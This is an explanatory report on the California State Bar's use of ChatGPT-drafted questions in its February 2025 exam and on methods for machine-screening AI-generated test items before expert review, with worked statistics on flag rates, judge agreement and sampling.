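In its defence, the State Bar pointed to a reliability of .89 for the 171 scored questions, well above the usual minimum of .80. It also compared the average discrimination of the scored AI questions (.18) with that of Kaplan's (.21) and the first-year questions (.19). Those averages leave out the questions with negative discrimination. The average for all the AI questions that candidates answered was .13. The reliability is good evidence that the exam ranked candidates consistently, but it doesn't show that the answer keys were right.

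### Whether AI drafting was to blame

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 45% and 16%. But with only 29 questions, the true flag rate for questions drafted this way could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 62%. Other explanations are harder to rule out because the AI questions differed from the rest in other ways besides who wrote them.

The 29 questions differed from the others in subject matter. Twenty-three were in contracts, criminal law and procedure, or torts, including all 13 that were flagged. Kaplan and the first-year exam supplied 64 questions in the same subjects, of which 11 (17%) were flagged. The subjects therefore don't explain the result, but the topics within them might. ACS was filling gaps in the first-year questions, so there may be few human-written questions on the same topics for comparison.

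The other six AI questions were in civil procedure, evidence and real property, and none was flagged. They probably all came from the November trial, because ACS later filled gaps only in the three first-year subjects. If so, the State Bar had chosen them for their good statistics. In that trial, 11 of ACS's 14 questions (79%) were selected for February, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 35 (69%). Pretesting may therefore explain part of the difference between good and bad AI questions. It can't explain all of the difference between sources, since the 54 first-year questions hadn't been in the trial either, and only 15% of them were flagged.

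Haste is another possible cause, since ACS received the request at the end of October and the State Bar finalised the exam on 10 January. A fair test would have given lawyers and ChatGPT the same topics, the same ten weeks and the same review. The result is also weak evidence about current models, or about a process in which lawyers write the prompts and check the first drafts.

A statistical flag doesn't mean that a question is legally wrong, and none of the six questions that the expert thought might be legally wrong came from ChatGPT. If those six had been spread over the exam at random, there would have been about a 39% chance that none fell among ChatGPT's 29 questions, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's questions were more legally reliable. The expert could also have missed legal errors in them.

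The Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* reports that some candidates had suspected AI before the State Bar disclosed it, pointing to typos and strange wording. Those were poor clues, because only 29 questions were AI-generated, so at least 31 of the 60 that needed small corrections came from Kaplan or the first-year exam.

### What the reviewers caught

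The auditor checked how reviewers had judged the 29 questions later removed from scoring. The panels had found issues in 17 (59%) and accepted the other 12. The expert saw 25 of the 29 in his first review and passed all of them after making his own revisions. The admissions office then approved all 29. The auditor concluded that the process should have identified nearly all the questions with problems.

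That conclusion requires knowing how often the panels objected to sound questions, which the California State Auditor doesn't report. Finding issues in 59% would be a good result if the panels had objected to only 10% of the 171 scored questions, but useless if they had objected to 59% of those too. The 17 objections also came before revision, so the panels may have spotted the faults in those questions and the revisions may have failed to fix them.

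Removal from scoring is also only a rough measure of whether a question was bad. ACS removed 17 questions for negative discrimination and another eight to bring the total down to 175. One of those eight performed acceptably, with a discrimination of .23 and 66% correct answers. The last four were removed because the expert had legal doubts about them. Nineteen flagged questions were still scored.

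The published figures do allow a comparison for the expert's final reading. He objected to 66 of the 200 questions, counting both small corrections and legal doubts. For a fair comparison, the four questions that ACS removed because of his objections should be counted among those it had first intended to keep.

| ACS's first selection | Questions | Expert objected |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of scoring | 25 | 9 (36%) |
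| Kept for scoring | 175 | 57 (33%) |

His objections were almost as common among the questions ACS kept as among those it left out. His approval was therefore no substitute for pretesting, but this isn't evidence that he was bad at his job. Most of his objections concerned wording and grammar, which may have little effect on how a question performs, and nobody had asked him to predict statistics. The numbers may be slightly off because the auditor could not determine how reliable the State Bar's tracking spreadsheet was.

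Neither the audit nor the petition breaks down the panels' verdicts by question source, so there is no way to tell whether AI drafts were harder to review. Automation bias probably doesn't explain what the panels missed, because they didn't know which questions came from AI.

### One contractor in several roles

ACS recommended the larger trial, wrote questions for it, ran the panels that reviewed those questions, analysed the results and chose which questions to score. The auditor said this made it appear that one company could influence every stage, and the State Bar accepted that it increased the risk of a perceived conflict of interest.

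There is no sign that ACS hid poor results. The 45% figure comes from its own analysis, and it removed all six of its questions with negative discrimination. But some decisions required judgement. In criminal law and procedure, ACS left out a first-year question with a discrimination of .04 and kept one of its own with .03. It could defend this choice because it had written its questions to cover neglected topics. The choice also turned out well, because the first-year question was one of the six questions with doubtful law. An independent analyst might have made the same choice, but candidates would have had less reason to question it.

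Separating the roles also has a practical benefit, because a company that wrote a question may be slower to see that its answer key is wrong, even if the company is honest. The auditor recommends that different contractors handle different stages, with independent approval and formal oversight whenever one contractor has several roles.

### Who knew and who was answerable

California's Supreme Court has final authority over the bar exam. Below it, the Committee of Bar Examiners was responsible for the exam's content, and the State Bar's Board of Trustees approved contracts. In its October 2024 petition, the State Bar told the court that Kaplan would develop the questions. Staff in the admissions office didn't tell the committee, the board or the State Bar's executive director that ACS was also writing some questions, or that it was using AI.

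In April 2025, the California Supreme Court learned that the State Bar had used AI in developing the exam. At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025) recounts that the State Bar mentioned this towards the end of a press release about the exam. The justices then asked how and why it had used AI and what it had done to ensure the questions were reliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025). Even the committee's chair, Alex Chan, seems to have been poorly informed. GovTech reports that he said AI had not necessarily been used to create the questions, but the petition shows that ChatGPT had produced the drafts.

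Staff asked ACS for the February questions two days before the deadline for ordering NCBE's exam. If they had immediately told the committee that the new exam had a gap and that a statistics contractor would fill it with ChatGPT, the committee could at least have considered ordering NCBE's exam instead. Candidates had less use for the information before the exam, since it wouldn't have changed how they studied. But they had a fair claim to be told, before they had to guess, how the State Bar had made an exam that could keep them out of their profession.

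The auditor could not establish who made the decision, and nobody still at the State Bar could say. A former programme director had emailed the request to ACS and copied in the former director of admissions. No rule required either of them to tell senior leaders. The panels and the expert can't fairly be held responsible for the result, because they had no say over the timetable or the sources of the questions.

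The auditor criticized the State Bar for making a major change without a structured process or the knowledge of the people in charge, but wrote that using AI "was not inherently problematic". The Supreme Court had itself encouraged the State Bar in October 2024 to look into new technologies such as AI. That encouragement can't have prompted the first use, because staff had discussed AI drafting with ACS in May and asked the company for questions in September.

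Executive director Leah Wilson said the State Bar had confidence in the questions' validity. The court accepted the scoring on 2 May 2025 but remained concerned about the "previously undisclosed use of artificial intelligence" and ordered a return to NCBE's questions for July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

### Changes since the exam

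A November 2025 framework requires staff to get the board's approval before anyone uses AI to develop or draft bar exam questions. A new policy requires review panellists to be licensed lawyers in good standing with evidence of relevant expertise, and the State Bar must recruit them openly. The committee has approved a plan for 21 subject-matter experts, three for each subject. In its petition, the State Bar promised professional copyediting as the last step of review.

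The petition also proposed that two experts judge each question's accuracy, with a third to break ties. This may catch only slightly more faulty questions than one expert would. Suppose each expert independently catches 70% of faulty questions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The first two experts would both catch 49% of the faulty questions and disagree about another 42%. The third would side with the objector in 70% of those disagreements, which adds 29 percentage points and brings the total to 78%. If one objection were enough to hold a question back, the first two experts would stop 91% of the faulty questions without a third. They would also hold back 19% of the sound questions, compared with about 3% under the tie-break rule, so the State Bar would need more drafts and more time. A third expert who reads the objector's reasons may do better than these figures suggest.

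The California State Auditor made several further recommendations, all of which the State Bar accepted. The auditor said the State Bar should decide how many questions each topic needs before anyone starts writing, allow enough time to make and check corrections before an exam, and have a manager approve any request for work outside a contractor's agreed role. When the audit was published in July 2026, the State Bar still had no policy requiring staff to refer major changes in exam development to its leaders. The auditor gave it until January 2027 to adopt one.

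The State Bar may not need its new review process for long. It has asked the Supreme Court to adopt NCBE's NextGen Uniform Bar Exam starting in July 2028. If the court agrees and doesn't add a California section, the State Bar will stop developing its own multiple-choice questions for the bar exam.

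## Machine screening before expert review

A testing programme that drafts with a model can produce far more than its experts have time to review. The State Bar of California needed only 200 questions, few enough for one expert to read them all, but in Duolingo's 2022 pilot, GPT-3 wrote more than 14,000 reading passages and people reviewed 789 of them. At that scale, software has to discard most drafts before an expert sees any. A programme can then truthfully say that experts reviewed every item on the finished test, even though they saw only a small share of what the model wrote.

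A filter can pass a faulty draft, which an expert may still catch, or discard a sound one, which no expert will see unless someone checks the rejects.

### Critics, solvers and duplicate filters

The simplest filter is a critic, a second model (or the same one with new instructions) that looks for faults in a draft. *ActuBench* (2026), a system for writing questions on actuarial science, has one model draft the item, another write the distractors and a third verify both. A draft that fails gets one repair and one recheck.

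There is some evidence that critics help. *LiveClin* (2026), which presents a set of clinical questions for testing AI systems, compared several arrangements on 200 case reports. Physicians confirmed 84.5% of the questions as accurate when one model worked alone and 93.0% when a critic was added, so the critic cut the error rate by more than half. At that rate, a 200-question exam would still contain about 14 inaccurate questions.

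A solver answers each item without seeing the key, and software compares its answer with the key. If 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong key and the solver answers 95% of items correctly, its answers will differ from the key on about 48 of the 50 faulty drafts and about 48 of the 950 sound ones. An expert then has about 95 mismatches to review instead of 1,000 drafts to solve, and two or three wrong keys may go undetected. More will go undetected if the solver makes the same mistakes as the item writer. A solver that picks a single answer can also miss a second correct one, so it should judge each option separately.

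Duplicate filters use text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match, and it equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), another test for AI systems, admits a new item only if its similarity to every existing item is below 0.8. This filter detects repetition but not faults. It would probably treat the sound and ambiguous versions of the coat question as duplicates, and it might keep the ambiguous one.

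The same project also requires at least three of five leading models to answer an item incorrectly. That makes sense for a test meant to be hard for AI, but a model's correct answer is also marked incorrect when the item's key is wrong. In a test for people, the same result is a reason to send the item to an expert.

### VeriMath: 94% from the verifier, about 56% from experts

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tests repeated verification on mathematics items for the final year of school in Vietnam. A model drafts an item from a curriculum requirement and a few real exam questions. The same model, told to act as a strict teacher, then solves and checks the draft. The item must pass three checks in a row. If it fails one, the model revises it and the count starts again, with at most three revisions.

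One example was an item about where a curve has a slope of −3. The first two answers were wrong. The third, −4, was right but incomplete, because 4 also worked. The last revision added the condition that x is negative, and the item passed.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the system with two fairly small models on the same 50 requirements. Mathematics teachers then reviewed most of the accepted items without knowing which model had written them.

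| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 47 of 50 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Reviewed by experts | 44 | 39 |
| Passed by experts | 25 (56.8%) | 22 (56.4%) |
| Mathematically correct | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| Matched the curriculum | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Suitable level (out of 5) | 3.83 | 3.64 |
| Clarity (out of 5) | 4.10 | 3.69 |

Most of the gap between 94% and 56% comes from low ratings for level and clarity, not from wrong mathematics. To pass, an item also needed at least 4 out of 5 on both ratings, and many fell short. The verifier was therefore fairly good at checking what a solver can check, but much less useful for deciding whether an item suited these students and this exam.

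The experts may also have missed a second correct answer in one of the items they failed, which asks for the equation of a plane. Option A, the key, is 5x − 2y − 3z = 0, and option C is −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying either equation by −1 gives the other, so they describe the same plane and both answers are correct. The item had passed the verifier three times in a row, and two experts rated it mathematically correct, failing it only for poor clarity. Unless the English translation introduced the mistake, both the verifier and the experts missed it. Algebra software would have found it, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding such checks.

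Three passes are no better than one if the verifier can't detect a fault, just as adding human reviewers doesn't help if they all share a blind spot. The study had no group of unverified drafts, so it doesn't show how much the checks improved the items.

### How far model judges agree

In a closed loop, a judge's criticisms also shape later drafts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, built a closed loop for English language items for grades 1 to 12 in American schools. The model drafts an item and then looks for flaws in it, for example by putting each accepted answer into the blank to see whether it fits. A commercial AI evaluator scores the result. The system stores the evaluator's corrections and adds relevant ones to new prompts. By the final run it had stored 44,844 corrections, and 97.8% of the 9,074 items in that run passed.

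No teacher or student saw the items, so the 97.8% shows only that the system had become good at producing items that one evaluator would accept. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving a sample of the items to three other models without the first evaluator's verdicts. The table shows the share of items each model accepted, out of about 100 of each type.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
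|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |

The judges gave similar totals for multiple-choice items but not for fill-in-the-blank items, whose key has to list every acceptable answer. Gemini and GPT-5.1 mostly flagged the key as incomplete. In an earlier trial, adding rules to the prompt didn't solve this, because rules that removed wrong answers from the key also tended to remove right ones.

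Judges with similar totals can also disagree about individual items. Chen and colleagues found that, after adjusting for how rarely items fail in production, chance-corrected agreement between the original evaluator and the new judges was only about .13. When nearly everything passes, two judges can agree on most items and still reject different ones. A test maker that changed its judge might therefore keep the same pass rate but send experts a different set of problems.

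Model judges can also be too generous, as the trial of the STAIR-AIG review tool suggested. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, Kim, Khalil and Shin report a comparison of the same design, in which an expert and language models rated 18 items for 12- to 14-year-olds on a three-point scale. For each of several parts of the items, the expert gave two of the 18 (11%) the lowest rating. The models rarely used it, and o3-mini gave every set of answer options the same rating. The expert's objections included needless jargon and answers that appeared word for word in the passage. The models are old, and the researchers didn't try prompts designed to find particular faults.

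### Predicting rejection from past decisions

A programme with a large item bank can train a filter on its past decisions to accept or reject items. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, used 52,759 mathematics and English items from a large American school testing programme, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. They trained a classifier on the text of each item and a short critique by a small language model. Without this training, the small model did no better than chance at accepting or rejecting items.

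At the standard threshold, the classifier caught 64% of the rejected items in a test set and correctly passed 81% of the accepted ones. Lowering the threshold raised the first figure to 90% and cut the second to 42%. Applied to 1,000 drafts of which 34% are unsuitable, those rates give:

| | Standard threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable drafts caught (of 340) | 218 | 306 |
| Suitable drafts discarded (of 660) | 125 | 383 |
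| Drafts left for experts | 657 | 311 |
| Unsuitable drafts among them | 122 (19%) | 34 (11%) |

Maeda and Lu suggest the lower threshold for AI drafts because they are easy to replace. Experts would then read fewer than a third of the drafts and find fewer bad ones among them. But losing the 383 suitable drafts matters little only if they resemble the ones that remain. The classifier tended to reject harder items, so using it could make a test easier without anyone intending it.

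The classifier was also poor at finding fairness problems. At the standard threshold, it caught only 27% of the items that the programme had rejected for bias, sensitivity or accessibility, and Maeda and Lu conclude that people still need to review for these. The researchers had left out answer keys, images and reading passages, so the classifier couldn't check a key. It is unknown how well it would perform on a language model's drafts, which may have different faults from the items in this bank.

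### Simulated test takers

Filters of this kind learn from past items, whereas simulated test takers are meant to show how people would respond to a new one. In the simplest version, developers ask a model how hard an item is. In more elaborate versions, they have many models answer the item, or have one model answer as students of different abilities.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tried both approaches on 667 items from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. Six models rated the items and compared them in pairs, and 13 answered them. Predictions from the best combinations correlated with real difficulty at .447 and .494 on items held back for testing. The best earlier system had reached about .25 on the same medical licensing items. Comparing pairs was the most useful method,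 and the simulated answers added little.

A correlation of .45 is modest. If a test maker divided items into an easier and a harder half on this basis, about 65% would be in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. That could help a team choose which drafts to pretest first, but it can't replace the pretest.

Results elsewhere vary widely. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models directly estimated the percentage of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 who would answer correctly. These estimates had correlations close to zero with the real percentages, though simulated students did better. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) reports a correlation of about .78 on unseen questions, using features that a language model extracted from the items. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends simulated pretesting for low-stakes use only.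 More capable models may not solve every problem, because they have to reproduce a weak candidate's mistakes. Xiong and colleagues cite research on more than 20 models in which the most capable were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge.

Simulated answers can also look statistically sound while a whole group of people is missing. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 simulated people matched to them by age, education, region and sex. Both groups rated how well they could do 14 digital tasks, from "not at all" to "very much". The simulated answers had a reliability of about .94, close to that of the human answers.

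Yet real people chose "not at all" for 21.5% of the computer tasks and 13.7% of the mobile ones, while the simulated people chose it for 0.2% and 0.3%. Even when the description said that someone had not used the internet for a month, the model usually chose the second-lowest answer. A developer who relied on these data would have merged the two lowest answers and added only harder computer tasks. The human data showed that the scale needed both answers and also easier tasks.

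### How a technical setting changes what experts see

The filters described so far judge or predict quality. Software can also choose which of many acceptable items to show an expert. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (Brooks, 2026) shows how much that selection can depend on a setting few experts would think to ask about.

The study used two language models, each under two sets of instructions, to write 32,000 personality statements in four separate pools of 8,000. The statements covered the Big Five traits, each divided into four attributes, such as "curious" under Openness. Each pool had 400 statements for each of the 20 attributes.

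Brooks then screened each pool in the same way. An embedding model turned the statements into numbers. Software removed statements that were too similar to others, and then those that didn't group consistently with others across repeated analyses. It ranked the rest by how much closer each was to the description of its own attribute than to any other attribute's description. Finally, it chose two statements per attribute for the 40-item candidate form that an expert would review, and two more per attribute as alternates.

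Brooks ran this process with five embedding models, keeping the statements and rules the same. Forms from the same pool shared a median of only 6 of their 40 items. Every form that could be compared was complete, with two statements for each attribute, so counting only the filled places would have shown no difference.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Four statements compete for two places under "curious", and the numbers show how well each matches the description:

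| Statement | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| I look things up when I don't know the answer. | **.82** | .78 |
| I ask a lot of questions. | **.81** | .80 |
| I like finding out how machines work. | .80 | **.82** |
| I read about subjects outside my job. | .79 | **.81** |

The two forms have no statement in common, yet no score differs by more than .04. With up to 400 candidates for each attribute, many will be this close to the cutoff. The embedding models in the study agreed fairly well about which statements were similar overall, but on average only one of the top four statements for an attribute was the same across models.

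The five embeddings sometimes matched the same statement to different traits. Three matched a statement about acknowledging someone else's greater skill most closely to "humble", and two matched it to "compassionate". An expert could have discussed which trait the statement measured, but in this process the embedding determined the match before any expert was involved.

Changing only the final rule had a smaller effect than changing the embedding. Brooks used two methods to decide which statements grouped consistently. Forms that accepted a statement if either method kept it shared a median of 29 of 40 items with forms that required both. The comparison isn't quite even, because a new embedding affects several steps and the rule affects only one.

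Two forms drawn at random from the same pool would share about 0.2 items, so an overlap of six is far more than chance would produce. It doesn't prove harm either, because two quite different forms could work equally well if most of the 400 statements about curiosity are good. Brooks had no experts review the forms and no one answer the items, so the study can't show whether the forms differed in quality or which was best.

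Screening can also remove every statement for an attribute, which is more worrying. Brooks screened the statements in batches of 80, with 20 for each of a trait's four attributes. Under the stricter grouping method, one embedding model left an attribute with no statements in 119 of 1,596 cases (7.5%), and another did so in 27 of 1,600 (1.7%). Combining 20 batches filled the gaps before the forms were built. A small team with only one batch might not notice that an attribute was missing.

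### Freeing experts or deciding for them

Supporters of machine screening can argue that experts should spend their time on questions only they can answer. A physician who reads 1,000 drafts to remove repeated options and bad arithmetic has less attention left for items like the Guillain-Barré question. Hidden selection is also not new, because reviewers have never seen the items that human writers thought of and dropped.

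The opposing argument is that those writers were experts and dropped different questions from one another, while a filter applies one rule to every draft. If that rule tends to reject hard items, or items that use one meaning of "humble", it removes thousands of drafts for the same reason. The experts who approve the rest may have the knowledge and authority that effective oversight requires but no way to see which drafts the filter removed.

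Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different filters. Software can safely discard a draft when the check has a definite answer, such as whether two options are identical or a calculation is wrong. Whether an item is too hard, unfair or a poor example of curiosity is a judgement about the test, so it is safer for software to sort or flag the drafts and for experts to approve any threshold that removes them. This takes more expert time, and a programme with 14,000 drafts can't do it for every one, but it can at least keep the rejected drafts and show experts a selection.

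Brooks recommends giving reviewers the alternates, the items on which methods disagreed, the strong candidates that just missed the cutoff, and a list of attributes at risk of disappearing. von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, proposes logging each draft's inputs, the model version, the checks it passed or failed, and the decision to admit or reject it. She also wants the test plan in a form that software can enforce, so that the software could report a skill with no items. But she points out that enforcement only shows that items conform to the plan, which may itself be wrong.

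### Moving experts upstream

Experts who can't read every draft can instead work on the instructions that produce the drafts. A 2026 study tested this idea on a related task involving Q-matrices, which are tables that record the skills each item needs. The coat question, for example, would have a 1 under "percentages" and a 0 under "reading graphs". Experts usually fill in these tables by hand, which takes a long time for a large item bank.

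In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models label each question in a published 26-question test about heat and temperature with common misconceptions instead of skills. With an early prompt, the models often marked a misconception just because it shared a keyword with the question. Five physics education researchers then labelled the same five questions, explained their reasoning and agreed on examples to add to the prompt.

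Zhang and colleagues compared the tables by measuring how well each one helped predict the answers of about 614 students. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score .5. The test's original expert-made table scored .717. GPT-5's table scored .727 before the researchers gave the model examples and .780 after.

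Five labelled questions therefore seem to have improved the whole table. The .780 is the best result from dozens of combinations of model, prompt and confidence level, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, but the expert examples helped in nearly all of them. Better prediction doesn't prove that the students held the misconceptions in the table. Zhang and colleagues argue that expert effort need not grow in proportion to the number of items. Their experts labelled almost a fifth of a short test on one subject, so that claim still needs to be tested on a large item bank.

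In item writing, experts could read the first 50 drafts, correct the prompt and the sample items, and repeat this until the same faults stop appearing. One correction can then improve thousands of drafts. This method works best for recurring faults, such as those caused by the prompt that asked for a mean when the plan called for choosing an average. Isolated faults will remain, and someone has to estimate how many.

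### What a clean sample of 100 can show

Suppose a filter has passed 1,000 items, and experts check 100 of them at random and find nothing wrong. If the faulty share of a large bank is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

| Faulty share of the bank | Chance that 100 random items are all sound |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A clean sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 3% of the items are faulty, but only weak evidence that fewer than 1% are. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the fault rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean items. In the bank of 1,000, as many as 28 faulty items could remain among the 900 that nobody read. A 200-question exam drawn from a bank with 3% faulty items would contain six faulty questions on average.

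This assumes that the experts notice every fault in the sample. If they catch 70%, the limit rises from about 3% to 4.2%. A clean sample sets no limit on faults that none of the experts can recognise.

The sample can also miss a cluster of related errors. If 20 of the 1,000 items are about a legal rule that has changed, the sample has a 12% chance of including none of them. Sampling from every topic makes this less likely. Experts can also check items that seem risky, but they should count those separately, because they aren't typical of the bank.

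*VIRA-Bench* (2026), a set of questions for testing how well AI systems understand tutoring videos, combined a random sample with a targeted one. After automatic filtering, three experts checked 300 items drawn at random from every category and 60 that looked risky, and the team removed four. If all four came from the random part, the fault rate in that part was 1.3%, and the roughly 970 items that the experts didn't check would probably contain about 13 more faulty ones. Removing the faulty items from a sample doesn't fix the rest of the bank, so a team also has to find out what caused each fault, search for others like it, and draw a new sample.

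A licensing exam form needs only a few hundred items, so experts can read every item that is about to enter a form, even when the bank is very large. They can use samples to check the filter that chose those items.

Test developers should also sample the rejected items, because finding no flaws in a sample of accepted items doesn't show what the filter removed. If experts judge 40 of 100 random rejects to be sound, about two in five of the discarded drafts were probably usable. If most of those 40 assess the same skill, the filter may be removing that skill from the test.
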